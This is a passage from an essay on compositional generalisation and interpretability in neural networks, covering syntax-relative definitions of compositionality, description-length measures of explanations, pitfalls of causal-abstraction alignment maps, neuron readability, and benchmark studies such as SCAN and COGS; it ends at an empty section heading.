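Suppose a network has learned the last-digit rule and gives the right value for numerals of any length. If someone reads numerals from the left and searches the network for a component that combines "three" with the value of the remaining digits, they will not find one. The network generalises and has a part that is simple to describe, but it is not interpretable under that person's syntax. To interpret it, they would first have to learn to split numerals the way the network does.

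The parts in an interpreter's explanation may also be too coarse. If the training set contains no "around right", an explanation that treats "around left" as a single part may be accurate for every training command but provide no way to predict what the network will do with "jump around right".

A network may have a syntax of its own that matches neither the task's nor the interpreter's. Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that succeeds outside its training set should have built its outputs from some parts by some rule, so it is more useful to ask whether those parts and rules are the ones people believe in. They trained networks on operations such as copying and reversing strings of up to five letters. All the networks were nearly perfect at those lengths. At six letters, the recurrent network's accuracy dropped to zero, while the Transformer still got some answers right on strings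 of up to nine. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the recurrent network may have used different procedures for different lengths instead of learning one general version of each operation. If so, a person looking inside it would not find a single part that means "copy".

### The objection that anything can count as compositional

If compositionality is relative to a syntax that anyone may choose, the claim that a model is compositional might be uninformative. For example, the forty-row table is syntactically compositional relative to a syntax with forty parts, one for each command.

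Insisting on a sensible syntax doesn't remove the problem, because someone can hide the table in the meanings of the parts. Zadrozny discusses the phrase "high seas", which means the open sea and has nothing to do with height. We can still make it compositional by defining "high" case by case, so that it yields a high wall when combined with "wall" and the open sea when combined with "seas". Zadrozny proves that a trick of this kind always works. For any assignment m of meanings to expressions, however irregular, there is a second assignment μ for which

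μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation states the principle of compositionality, that the meaning of *s* joined to *t* is the meaning of *s* applied to the meaning of *t*. The second equation recovers the original meaning. The new meaning of each expression is in effect a list of its old meaning and the results of joining it to every other expression. Even a network that answered SCAN commands at random would therefore have a compositional semantics. Requiring the meanings to be computable does not rule out this construction, because μ is computable whenever m and the set of expressions are.

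Duneau accepts that some syntaxes make compositionality vacuous, but requires a syntax to have finitely many parts and rules, so nobody can list every sentence of an infinite language as a part. Such a list is still possible for a finite language such as SCAN. Duneau also requires g to assign consistent values to all fragments, which rules out a plain dictionary of sentences. But Zadrozny's lists also assign values to fragments, and Duneau concedes that g could still be vacuous, for instance by sending everything to the same value.

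A better reply is to test the syntax itself, and Duneau adapts several such tests from Hupkes and colleagues. A syntax counts as systematic if swapping parts of the same type among some set of sentences produces new sentences. Ten commands made of simple commands and modifiers can yield all forty in this way, but they yield only the same ten if each command is treated as a single part.

Another of these tests concerns parts whose meaning depends on their surroundings. An analyst could treat an irregular "twice" as compositional by dividing it into a "twice" for "jump left", another for "walk left", and so on. The forty-command language would then need fifty parts if every modifier had a separate copy for each simple command, ten more than the table has rows. Duneau suggests measuring this redundancy but does not develop a way to do so, and acknowledges that the redundancy can move into the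 meanings instead. Zadrozny, in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, later proposed taking the simplest semantics that obeys the principle, which makes the problem one of description length.

The most convincing reply is to fix the syntax before looking at the model. In Duneau's framework, e_∇ comes from what we already believe about the task, and e\* from how people already understand the language. Zadrozny's remedy restricts meanings in a similar way, by allowing only functions from a chosen class, such as polynomials. Once the syntax and the allowed meanings are fixed, a claim of compositionality can turn out to be false. For example, the first-digit split of numerals fails if the rule may use only the values of the pieces, but it succeeds if a numeral's meaning may also include its length, because the rule can then multiply the first digit by the right power of ten. A claim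 of compositionality therefore has to specify the allowed kinds of meaning as well as the parts and rules.

People can still disagree about what makes a syntax good. Duneau remarks that when we say English is not quite compositional, we mean that the grammar that would make it compositional fails to meet standards we have left implicit. The word "trivial" has no agreed meaning either. *Compositionality as we see it, everywhere around us* (2021) also requires composition to be non-trivial, but in the sense that describing the parts may not be enough to describe the whole.

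### The objection that the parts may be too large to understand

If everyone agrees on e\* and the model runs e;g, then the model has a part for each word, but the part for "twice" might be a network with millions of weights. Duneau describes syntactic compositionality as breaking one black box into "smaller, and hopefully easier to understand, black boxes", but Definition 2 does not guarantee that the smaller boxes are easier to understand.

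Tull and colleagues warn that drawing a model as a diagram does not make it interpretable. A Transformer can be drawn this way, but its internal components typically have no prior meaning for people. They distinguish an abstract interpretation, which attaches a concept to a component ("this variable is brightness"), from a concrete one, which attaches concepts to its possible states ("0 is dark and 1 is bright"). Duneau relies mainly on abstract interpretations. With only an abstract interpretation, a reader knows that a box stands for "twice" but may not know that it repeats only the last action. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) solves this problem by requiring the label a part gets from its place in the syntax to agree with the label it gets from what it computes, a requirement the faulty "twice" would fail.

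Duneau replies that people can understand a model without reading every part. Since g gives a value to each fragment, researchers can run fragments and compare the results. To work out what rule "twice" follows without examining its weights, they might check whether "jump left twice" gives the same result as "jump left" followed by "jump left", and then try other commands. Duneau used such comparisons to explain the mistakes of a model that answers questions about short stories. Duneau admits that this understanding is less deep than in earlier work with colleagues, where each component was small enough for them to plot its effect directly. But researchers can still compare fragments when the components are too large to plot, and Duneau expects this to work for neural networks too.

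I find nothing wrong with this reply, but it brings back the problem of testing behaviour on a smaller scale.

Someone who tests "twice" only on single actions will conclude that it works, even if it fails on other inputs. Testing a part separately on a range of inputs is still less work than testing every command that contains it. This advantage shrinks as the parts grow, and in a model with only a few enormous parts, running one separately may teach researchers little more than running the whole model.

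Definition 2 concerns how a model divides into parts. It also does not require that studying those parts help anyone predict the model better, which is what the test proposed by Barez and colleagues measures. A model could satisfy the definition and still score zero on that test.

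## The view that understanding a network means finding a short and faithful description of it

Duneau's definitions start from a given syntax, and they allow the parts to be too big to understand. Another group of researchers treats finding the syntax as the main task. They take a trained network, look for different ways to divide it into parts, and prefer the division with the shortest accurate explanation. Interpretability then becomes a matter of degree, measurable in principle in bits.

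The approach grew out of a complaint that many methods in explainable AI explain a finished network's answers only approximately and from the outside. Critics such as Rudin argued that decisions about bail or loans call for models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules. Tull and colleagues extend this idea to any model whose diagram has enough parts that mean something to people. Such a diagram can guarantee, for example, that an input cannot affect an output if no path of wires leads from one to the other, whatever the boxes compute. Tull and colleagues leave open how a model could learn such a structure from data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies their diagrams to networks that have already been trained.

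### Parts that are not layers

The layers and units that engineers build into a network need not be the parts that matter for understanding it. Engineers can sometimes merge several layers into one, or spread one layer's work over several, without changing what the network computes. Researchers have also found circuits that run across layers. If one layer of a SCAN network did half the processing for "around" and half the processing for "right", a perfect description of that layer would not explain how the network handles either word.

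The 2026 paper arranges existing methods by how far they let researchers depart from the parts they were given.

| Method | What researchers may change | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the inputs that most affected an answer | Nothing, since they do not divide the network at all | Two networks that reach the same answers differently get the same explanation |
| Studies of attention heads, the units that move information between words in a Transformer | Nothing, since the heads themselves are the parts | Any function that spans several heads or takes up part of one |
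| Transcoders, trained substitutes for single layers | Each layer separately, if the substitute computes nearly the same thing | Regularities that run across layers |
| Attribution graphs, which trace how learned features affect one another | The whole network, if its final outputs stay nearly the same | A clear link from each new part to an original one |
| Weight-sparse Transformers, trained with most connections set to zero | Everything, since this is a new network | An explanation of any existing network |

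More freedom makes it easier to find natural parts and harder to say where they are in the original network.

### Two interpretations that must agree

As in Duneau's framework, a model is a diagram of parts plus an implementation, which gives each part a concrete computation, such as a grid of weights. An interpretation consists of two maps into terms that people understand. One map, I_S, explains a part by its place in the diagram. The other, I_C, explains a computation by what it does. If ⟦f⟧ is the computation that implements part f, the maps must agree:

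I_S(f) = I_C(⟦f⟧)

A researcher who uses only I_C, and applies it to the whole network, learns what the network does but not how, so a lookup table and a program that composes its answers would get the same explanation. A researcher who uses only I_S might label a component "twice" because of its position, without checking that it repeats anything.

Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, because "a mathematical function" is a true description of every part. The framework therefore also requires the explanation to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the part from it. Let r(f) be the rebuilt computation, and let d measure the distance between two computations. The explanation is compositionally faithful if

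d(⟦f⟧, r(f)) ≤ ε for every part f

where ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. The researcher also chooses d, which might compare the computations on ordinary text or on states produced by interventions, so an explanation can be faithful by one measure and not by another.

This condition builds on a distinction that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs match the model's, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps match too. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, an explanation that lets people rebuild every part also lets them recover the behaviour of the whole. This is true when the rebuilt parts are exact, but if they are only approximate, small errors can grow. If one part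 should output 2 and its rebuilt version outputs 2.1, a later part that multiplies by 100 turns an error of 0.1 into one of 10.

### Counting in bits

Many explanations may pass the faithfulness test, and the framework selects the shortest. This follows the minimum description length principle from statistics, which says that the best model of some data minimises the total number of bits needed to state the model and correct its errors. Here the data are the network's function, and the model is the explanation. Statisticians have to trade model length off against error because their data are noisy, but interpretability researchers have access to the whole network, so they can decide how faithful the explanation must be and then make it as short as possible.

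The length of an explanation depends on what its reader already knows, which makes it hard to compute. The framework replaces it with an upper bound that has two terms:

total = representation complexity + interpretation complexity

Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to write down the wiring and the computation inside each distinct part. It doesn't depend on the reader. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to state I_C for the computations the model uses. It resembles the length of a dictionary that translates those computations into human concepts, and it varies from reader to reader. Their sum is an upper bound because anyone with the parts, the wiring and the dictionary can work out the explanation.

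An invented network takes eight numbers about a picture, four for colour and four for shape, and gives scores for red, blue, square and circle. The colour scores depend only on the colour numbers, and the shape scores only on the shape numbers. The blue score is always the negative of the red score, and the circle score is always the negative of the square score. Each weight counts as 8 bits and each box or wire as 16, as in the paper's worked example. The figures for interpretation below are made up.

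If we draw the network as one box, the description takes 256 bits for the 32 weights and 48 bits for the box and its two wires. Half of the weights are zero, so we can instead draw a colour box and a shape box with eight weights each. This description takes 128 bits for the weights and 96 bits for the two boxes and four wires.

We can also save bits by using one box to reduce the eight inputs to two numbers and another to expand those into the four scores, since the scores contain only two independent numbers. This takes 24 weights (192 bits), two boxes and three wires (80 bits). The two middle numbers could be a colour score and a shape score, but the sum and difference of those scores would work just as well. Suppose we use the sum and difference, so that each middle number mixes colour with shape.

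| Breakdown | Representation | Interpretation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 304 | 100 | 404 |
| Colour box and shape box | 224 | 60 | 284 |
| Mixed numbers in the middle | 272 | 180 | 452 |

The *parsimony criterion* states when compression pays. A compressed breakdown has a total no larger than the original's exactly when

fall in representation complexity ≥ rise in interpretation complexity

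Separating colour from shape reduces the representation by 80 bits and also takes fewer bits to interpret, so it passes. The mixed version fails because it adds 80 bits of interpretation while removing 32 bits of representation.

The criterion is a rearrangement of the definition of the total, and its results are only as reliable as the numbers people put into it. It treats a bit of weights and a bit of human effort as interchangeable. If the mixed version had added only 30 bits of interpretation, it would have met the criterion, even though its parts would still be harder to understand than the single box. The result also depends on how many bits are assigned to each part of the network. With 64 bits for each box or wire, the single-box version takes 448 bits and the colour-and-shape version takes 512, so the separation no longer counts as compression. In the paper's worked example, the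 last step reduces representation complexity from 1,824 to 1,744 bits by removing both weights and wiring, so it would save bits whatever values were assigned to them. Many useful breakdowns will add wiring to remove weights, and for those the choice of values can decide the result.

Counting bits does help with the objection that anything can count as compositional. Zadrozny's trick of giving each word a list of its results with every other word is still allowed, but the lists are very long. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, use the same idea to measure the representations inside a network. They let Z be the representations of many inputs, and let W be a set of sentences in discrete symbols that describe them. K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Z, and K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that does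 so when given W. They define

compositionality of Z = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

If the representations Z take 1,000 bits to produce from nothing but only 200 bits given the sentences, the score is 5. A high score means that a simple rule turns the sentences into rich representations. The sentences use whichever symbols compress Z best. These need not belong to any human language, so a representation that nobody understands can still score highly.

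### What changes and what stays fixed

In this framework, a syntactic refinement turns one breakdown into another by replacing boxes with diagrams of smaller boxes that compute the same thing. All three breakdowns of the picture network therefore give the same scores for every picture. If the training set contained red squares, red circles and blue squares but no blue circles, the network would handle a blue circle equally well under all three. Its compositional generalisation stays the same, while the length of its explanation ranges from 284 to 452 bits.

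On this view, a network's interpretability depends on how somebody divides it up and who is reading the description, but its generalisation depends on neither. A better division may reveal which part makes a network fail on "jump around right", but the network will still fail. In practice, researchers let the refined model differ from the original within a small tolerance, so the two can disagree on some inputs. If those inputs include the held-out combinations, the refined model may generalise differently from the network it is supposed to explain.

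Preserving a network's function isn't enough to preserve its mechanism. If someone draws the forty-row table of SCAN commands as a single box, the fourteen-part program is a legitimate refinement of that box, even though the table doesn't work that way. Even an exact refinement preserves the original mechanism only down to the boxes in the first diagram, so researchers still need causal interventions to show that the network uses the new parts.

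### Explanatory optimism

People cannot always understand a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but usually no easier to follow. Anyone who hopes that compression will bring understanding must therefore also assume what they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The weak form of this principle is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system with implicit explanatory knowledge, within some limit on complexity.

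There is a reasonable argument for part of this. The world contains regularities. For example, one equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce the whole path of an ideal pendulum. Training data contain such regularities too, and a network does well on unseen data to the extent that it has captured them. So a network that generalises should contain structure, which makes a shorter description possible. The argument does not show that people could understand that description, because it might use concepts that no person has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often use concepts that are not obvious to people. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, cannot succeed unless the principle is true. This gives researchers a reason to hope that the principle is true, but it is not evidence for it.

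If the conjecture is right, networks that generalise will tend to be understandable once somebody has found the right way to break them into parts. This would link the two properties more loosely than Fodor and Pylyshyn did, since it allows exceptions. The words "most" and "important" also make the conjecture hard to refute, because a defender could always call a network's odd behaviour on a rare combination unimportant.

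The upper bound and the parsimony criterion in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* hold even if nobody can understand anything about a network. Optimism that networks can be understood enters with the choice of code, because the paper suggests giving shorter codes to breakdowns that people expect to be readable, such as those with few connections. If the code ranks breakdowns in the same order as their interpretation costs, every compression passes the criterion. Finding that order would take experiments with human readers, like the prediction test of Barez and colleagues. The paper also proposes that when such a code yields no successful compression, the parts have no simpler interpretation, but a poor search can also fail to find a compression that exists.

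### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction is one way to test whether a network uses the parts in an explanation. Researchers write the explanation as an algorithm with internal variables and look for each variable in the network's hidden state. For example, a sentence might introduce Juana and Kristi, mention that Kristi is giving something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. The network should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one variable, the order in which the names appear.

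The researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts the hidden state into new numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They replace those numbers with the ones from another sentence, convert the result back into a hidden state, and run the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of tests that succeed.

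Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Their theorem assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer;
- every output is reachable from some state of each layer;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order;
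- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that gives the right answers aligns perfectly with any such network. Roughly, each hidden state identifies the input that produced it, so a flexible enough map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself and make every replacement lead to a state with the required output.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, had learned to complete the sentences. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. With linear maps, accuracy on the largest model rose during training along with the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only at the end.

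One possible safeguard is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find this restriction appealing but say they cannot justify it formally, and other researchers have found information that networks do not store linearly. Another possible safeguard is to test the map on names that were not used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, accuracy was low. With familiar names, the maps had worked on held-out sentences even for the random networks, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem.

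These results weaken the evidence for explanatory optimism. A random network has learned nothing, yet a researcher can find a simple, readable algorithm that seems to match its internal steps. Finding such an algorithm for a trained network therefore does not show that the network works in a way humans can understand. The problem extends beyond alignment maps. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and several other methods also produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods produced apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

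A possible remedy is to count the map's description length as part of the interpretation complexity, because a very flexible map takes many bits to describe. A readable algorithm that needed an enormous map would then no longer look simple. This may be the best practical argument for the framework. So far, though, researchers have had more success in reducing representation complexity and have explored interpretation complexity much less. Earlier researchers faced the same choice between simple and powerful probes and tried several remedies, including description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled the question.

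### How readable single neurons are

A neuron is a unit whose activity is one number. Much of the search for better parts began because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express the activity of many neurons as a small number of active features. In 2026 several groups argued that this step may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as those learned features do.

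In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that a network's own mechanisms are its readable building blocks. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself" as well.

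Shone and Dunlap (2026), in Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a different Qwen model. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

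If these results hold up, the original units may often be good enough parts, and the dictionary from computations to human concepts may be shorter than people feared. But the description of how those parts connect may still be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs active for each word or word fragment to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Each of those neurons might have a clear one-line description, but nobody could read 286,000 lines to understand one step of a model's output.

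None of this work measures compositional generalisation, because none of it tests the models on combinations left out of training. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results are based on, and proposes repeating the tests on nonsense text and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt.

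## Does success on an unseen combination show that the network composed it?

The three views differ on how much a good score on held-out combinations reveals about a network's internals. But under all three, the score means little if the network could have answered correctly without combining anything, which is possible on many tests.

### Different sequences, same function

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of six letters. For example, "shift" moves each letter one place along the alphabet and "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, so "shift, sort" turns "jacket" into "kbdlfu" and then "bdfklu". A *direct* model learns to produce only the final string, while a *step-by-step* model also learns to write out the intermediate strings. In the basic experiment,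 they chose 80% of the possible sequences at random for training and tested the models on the rest.

Some different sequences of functions do the same thing. Let "filter" keep only the vowels, and let "mode" keep only the most frequent letter, breaking ties alphabetically. Three functions can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of functions | "jacket" | "bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
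| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
| mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |

The first three orders always agree, because all of them find the most frequent vowel. The last three also agree with one another, and all six agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences F and F′ *composition equivalent* over a set of inputs S if

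F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S

Suppose the training set contains "filter, sort, mode" and the test set contains "sort, filter, mode". A network passes if it treats the two alike. It has to learn that moving "sort" makes no difference here, which is a kind of generalisation, but it does not have to compute a function that it did not compute in training.

### Direct models without equivalent sequences

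To remove equivalences, Pruthi and colleagues used six random bijections. Each is a letter code that replaces every letter of the alphabet with a different letter, and no two letters get the same replacement. Different sequences of such codes almost never give the same result, and the researchers found no duplicates when they compared outputs on 1,000 strings.

On these functions, direct models got 0% of the unseen sequences right at every length from two to six functions, though they could apply their training sequences to new strings with 90 to 100% accuracy. One letter code followed by another is itself a letter code, so a direct model can learn each training sequence as a separate code, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book learner learns each phrase, without working out what any single function does.

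Adding an *identity* function, which does nothing, changed the result completely. Researchers often use one as padding to make all sequences the same length. With this padding, direct models scored close to 100% on unseen sequences of the same codes. Six codes and one identity can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but moving the identity has no effect, so these orders compute only 720 different functions, with seven orders for each. A random split almost always puts some of each function's seven orders in the training set. The models needed to have seen about four or five of the seven to get the others right.

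Pruthi and colleagues also used a more varied set of six functions: sort, filter, mode, shift, and two that join a pair of strings. They grouped equivalent sequences of all six functions, then swapped sequences between training and test to vary the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. Accuracy was 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent, 10% when half did, 44.9% when seven in ten did, and 78.2% when all did. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma-3-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, followed the same pattern.

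These figures depend on how closely two sequences must match to count as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of strings, then repeated the experiment with higher thresholds.

| Share of strings on which outputs must match | Accuracy with no equivalents in training | Accuracy when every test sequence has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
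| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

As the bottom row shows, a benchmark designer who removed only the near-exact duplicates would still record 84%, and might well conclude prematurely that the model composes.

The 1% threshold has a drawback of its own. Pruthi and colleagues put sequences in the same group if any chain of such matches connects them, so the 720 possible orders fall into only 14 groups. In the groups they display, most members end with the same few functions. Holding out a whole group therefore removes certain endings from training, which may explain part of the drop to 4%. The 0% on random letter codes is stronger evidence, because that split was random.

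### Equivalent programs in a language model

Pruthi and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama3-8B, an eight-billion-weight language model from 2024. The model had to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems with several solutions to each. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. They put four of the six solutions to none, five or all nine of these problems into the fine-tuning data, keeping the total amount of data constant.

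Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially when the model had trained on other solutions to the same problem, and only slightly when it had not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this result, so the model wasn't just recognising a name. Accuracy on a few problems improved even when no solutions had leaked into the training data, perhaps because similar programs appeared there under other names.

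The result fits the account from the small models but doesn't establish it. A model that has practised four solutions to a problem may have learned what they all compute, and it may also have got better at following that kind of code. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. Outside their artificial tasks, they could not control the length, order or structure of the programs. They also note that their findings mainly concern functions applied one after another and may not carry over to branching combinations.

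### Familiar functions in unfamiliar places

A test sequence can also be hard because its functions occur in places where the network has rarely seen them. If "filter" never came first in training, "filter, sort" is a new combination with a familiar function in a new position. If "filter" had come first, but never directly before "sort", only the pair would be new. Pruthi and colleagues use *module coverage* for how well the training sequences cover the positions and neighbours that each function has in the test. They measure the shift in positions by

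D = the average over positions of Σ P_test(f) log [P_test(f) / P_train(f)]

where P(f) is the proportion of sequences with function f in that position, and the sum runs over all the functions. Suppose "sort" comes first in three quarters of the training sequences and "shift" in the other quarter, and the test set reverses these proportions. The first position then contributes 0.55 to the average. It would contribute nothing if the proportions were the same, and the measure becomes infinite if a function occurs in a test position that it never had in training. That extreme case resembles Hadley's strong level of systematicity, where a word turns up in a new grammatical position.

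Accuracy fell steadily as this measure rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. It fell faster on the varied functions, and Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the shortcuts that equivalent sequences encourage. Changing the sequence length also shifts coverage, because it moves the padding. Step-by-step models trained on sequences of one length did well only at that length and similar lengths.

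### The case that Transformers can compose

None of this shows that Transformers cannot compose. Within a given length, the step-by-step models were nearly perfect on unseen sequences, including the random letter codes on which direct models scored zero.

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) had already reported a similar contrast in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. Each of the five positions in their sequences could hold one of four letter codes or the identity, giving 3,125 combinations. A step-by-step model trained on about 100 of these handled nearly all the rest, though training on the functions one at a time was not enough. A direct model failed to generalise even after training on 2,000 combinations.

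Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to how many times the network runs. A step-by-step model can apply one function, write down the result, and run again to apply the next. A direct model must apply the whole sequence in one run through its layers, so if it applies F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can do F then G but not G then F. To do both, it may need copies of each function in several layers. They prove that a Transformer with enough layers can solve the direct task, but in their experiments training did not produce such a solution.

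A sceptic could reply that much of this success comes from the step-by-step format. The training examples show what each function does by itself, and at test time the model only has to apply one function at a time to a string it has just written. The model is still composing functions, but across several runs rather than within one. The written steps are also not always a true record of how the model reached its answer. On the varied functions, Pruthi and colleagues found step-by-step models that gave the right final string after wrong intermediate ones. This never happened on the letter codes, where no shortcut was available.

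Direct models sometimes succeed on new functions. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues combined one of 25 letter codes with one of 25 permutations, which rearrange the positions of the letters. A direct model trained on 250 of the 625 pairs could handle all of them. Exact equivalence cannot explain this, because no two pairs compute the same function. A string of identical letters reveals which code the model applied, and a string of different letters then reveals the permutation. Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that direct models fail on sequences that compute something new therefore does not hold in general. Codes change what the letters are, while permutations change only where they are, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect this difference matters. It means the two operations can happen in either order, so a network needs only one copy of each.

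### What the standard benchmarks demand

Vegner and colleagues assessed which of Hadley's levels each of several well-known benchmarks requires. PCFG SET, in the table, is a set of string-editing tasks by Hupkes and colleagues. In COGS, which Kim and Linzen introduced in 2020, the network must produce a logical formula that gives the meaning of an English sentence.

| Test | What training leaves out | Level required |
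|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | Commands chosen at random | Probably weak |
| SCAN, length split | Commands with long action sequences | At least quasi |
| SCAN, "jump" split | "Jump" in any longer command | Strong, but without embedded clauses |
| PCFG SET, systematicity split | Certain pairs of operations | Weak |
| PCFG SET, productivity split | Sequences of nine or more operations | At least quasi |
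| COGS | Familiar words or phrases in certain new roles, and deeper embedding | Strong |

SCAN's random split is easy because the commands overlap so much. Even when Lake and Baroni withheld 98% of them, a short test command such as "jump left twice" still occurred about eight times on average within longer training commands. But requiring a high level of generalisation does not make a test valid. Vegner and colleagues cite work by Bastings and others in which models scored well on SCAN using simple modelling tricks and no structured representations.

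In tests with images, success depends heavily on how many features a test item shares with its nearest training example. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models to name features such as size, shape and colour. Suppose training leaves out small blue cubes but includes small red cubes. A network that has fused size and shape into a single "small cube" feature can still identify a small blue cube correctly. If training has no small cubes of any colour, that network will fail. On two of the six datasets, most models were almost perfect when test images shared at least two features with a training image, and struggled when some shared only one. SCAN has the same problem, because a network could treat "around right" as one part.

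### When the format decides the score

Low scores can also mislead. In one COGS test, phrases like "the cake on the table" occur only as objects in training ("Emma ate the cake on the table") and only as subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists nine earlier systems, all of which scored 0.

Wu and colleagues traced much of this to how COGS writes its formulas. COGS numbers each thing or person by the position of its word in the sentence. In training, phrases like "on the table" modify only grammatical objects, which come late in a sentence, so these phrases never attach to anything with a low number. The choice of number is notation and doesn't affect meaning. When Wu and colleagues added "um" to some training sentences and moved the object to the front in others, accuracy rose from 0 to 20.5%. On a different COGS test, with names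 that appear only in isolation in training, deleting the redundant symbols "x _" before each number raised a Transformer's accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1%.

ReCOGS, their revised benchmark, includes changes of this kind and also replaces the position numbers with random ones. A Transformer scored 4.5% on the subject test instead of 0, but ReCOGS as a whole was harder than COGS. The original position numbers had been helping the models elsewhere, and scores rose when Wu and colleagues put them back. Vegner and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they describe ReCOGS as producing much better scores on new structures. Changing the notation can raise or lower a score even when the meanings stay the same.

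Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, dispute part of this explanation. Wu and colleagues had also added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to the training sentences, and credited the improvement to the wider range of numbers. If so, adding the phrases only to subjects should be enough, since the low numbers occur there. Moisio and colleagues tried this and got 0.2%, compared with 32.0% when the phrases appeared in both subjects and objects.

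They argue that a network needs to see many kinds of noun phrase in the same roles before it treats noun phrases as interchangeable. When they added adjectives, relative clauses, plurals and other constructions to the training set, accuracy on the subject test rose from 1.7% to 92.4%. Adding the same quantity of text without new constructions did not help. The expanded training set still had no sentence with the structure of "The pizza in the oven burned", so this success is harder to dismiss than that of the direct models. It also suggests that the zeros on COGS came more from the training data than from any inability of Transformers to compose.

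### Right on the parts, wrong on the whole

Substituting one noun phrase for another may still be easier than applying several rules in turn. In 2023 Lake and Baroni proposed meta-learning for compositionality, in which a network practises on thousands of small invented languages. Each exercise gives a few example phrases with their translations into colour sequences, and the network has to translate new phrases in the same language. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the training and got 95.2% on the standard test. They then found that 178 of the test's 200 languages used combinations of rule types that had occurred in training, so the test mostly required attaching new words to familiar patterns.

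They designed a harder test from familiar material. One rule, f, reversed the order of its parts, and another, g, preserved it. The examples showed both rules and both ways of combining two of them. The test queries then used three rules, f, g and f. When asked about the inner part and the outer step separately, the Transformer got both right 98.8% of the time. It got none of the full queries right, and about 80% of its answers were the ones that would have been correct if all three rules had been f. On queries that used g, f and g, it got both parts right every time and the full query right 2.6% of the time.

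These queries were within the range of the training data, including in their length and types of rule, so neither unfamiliar material nor not having learned the parts explains the failure. The failure is good evidence that this network does not apply in a general way the rules it has been shown, despite its score of 95.2%. People might also find the queries hard, since nobody has yet tested people under these conditions, but that would not make the network's answers more consistent.

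### What a decisive test would need

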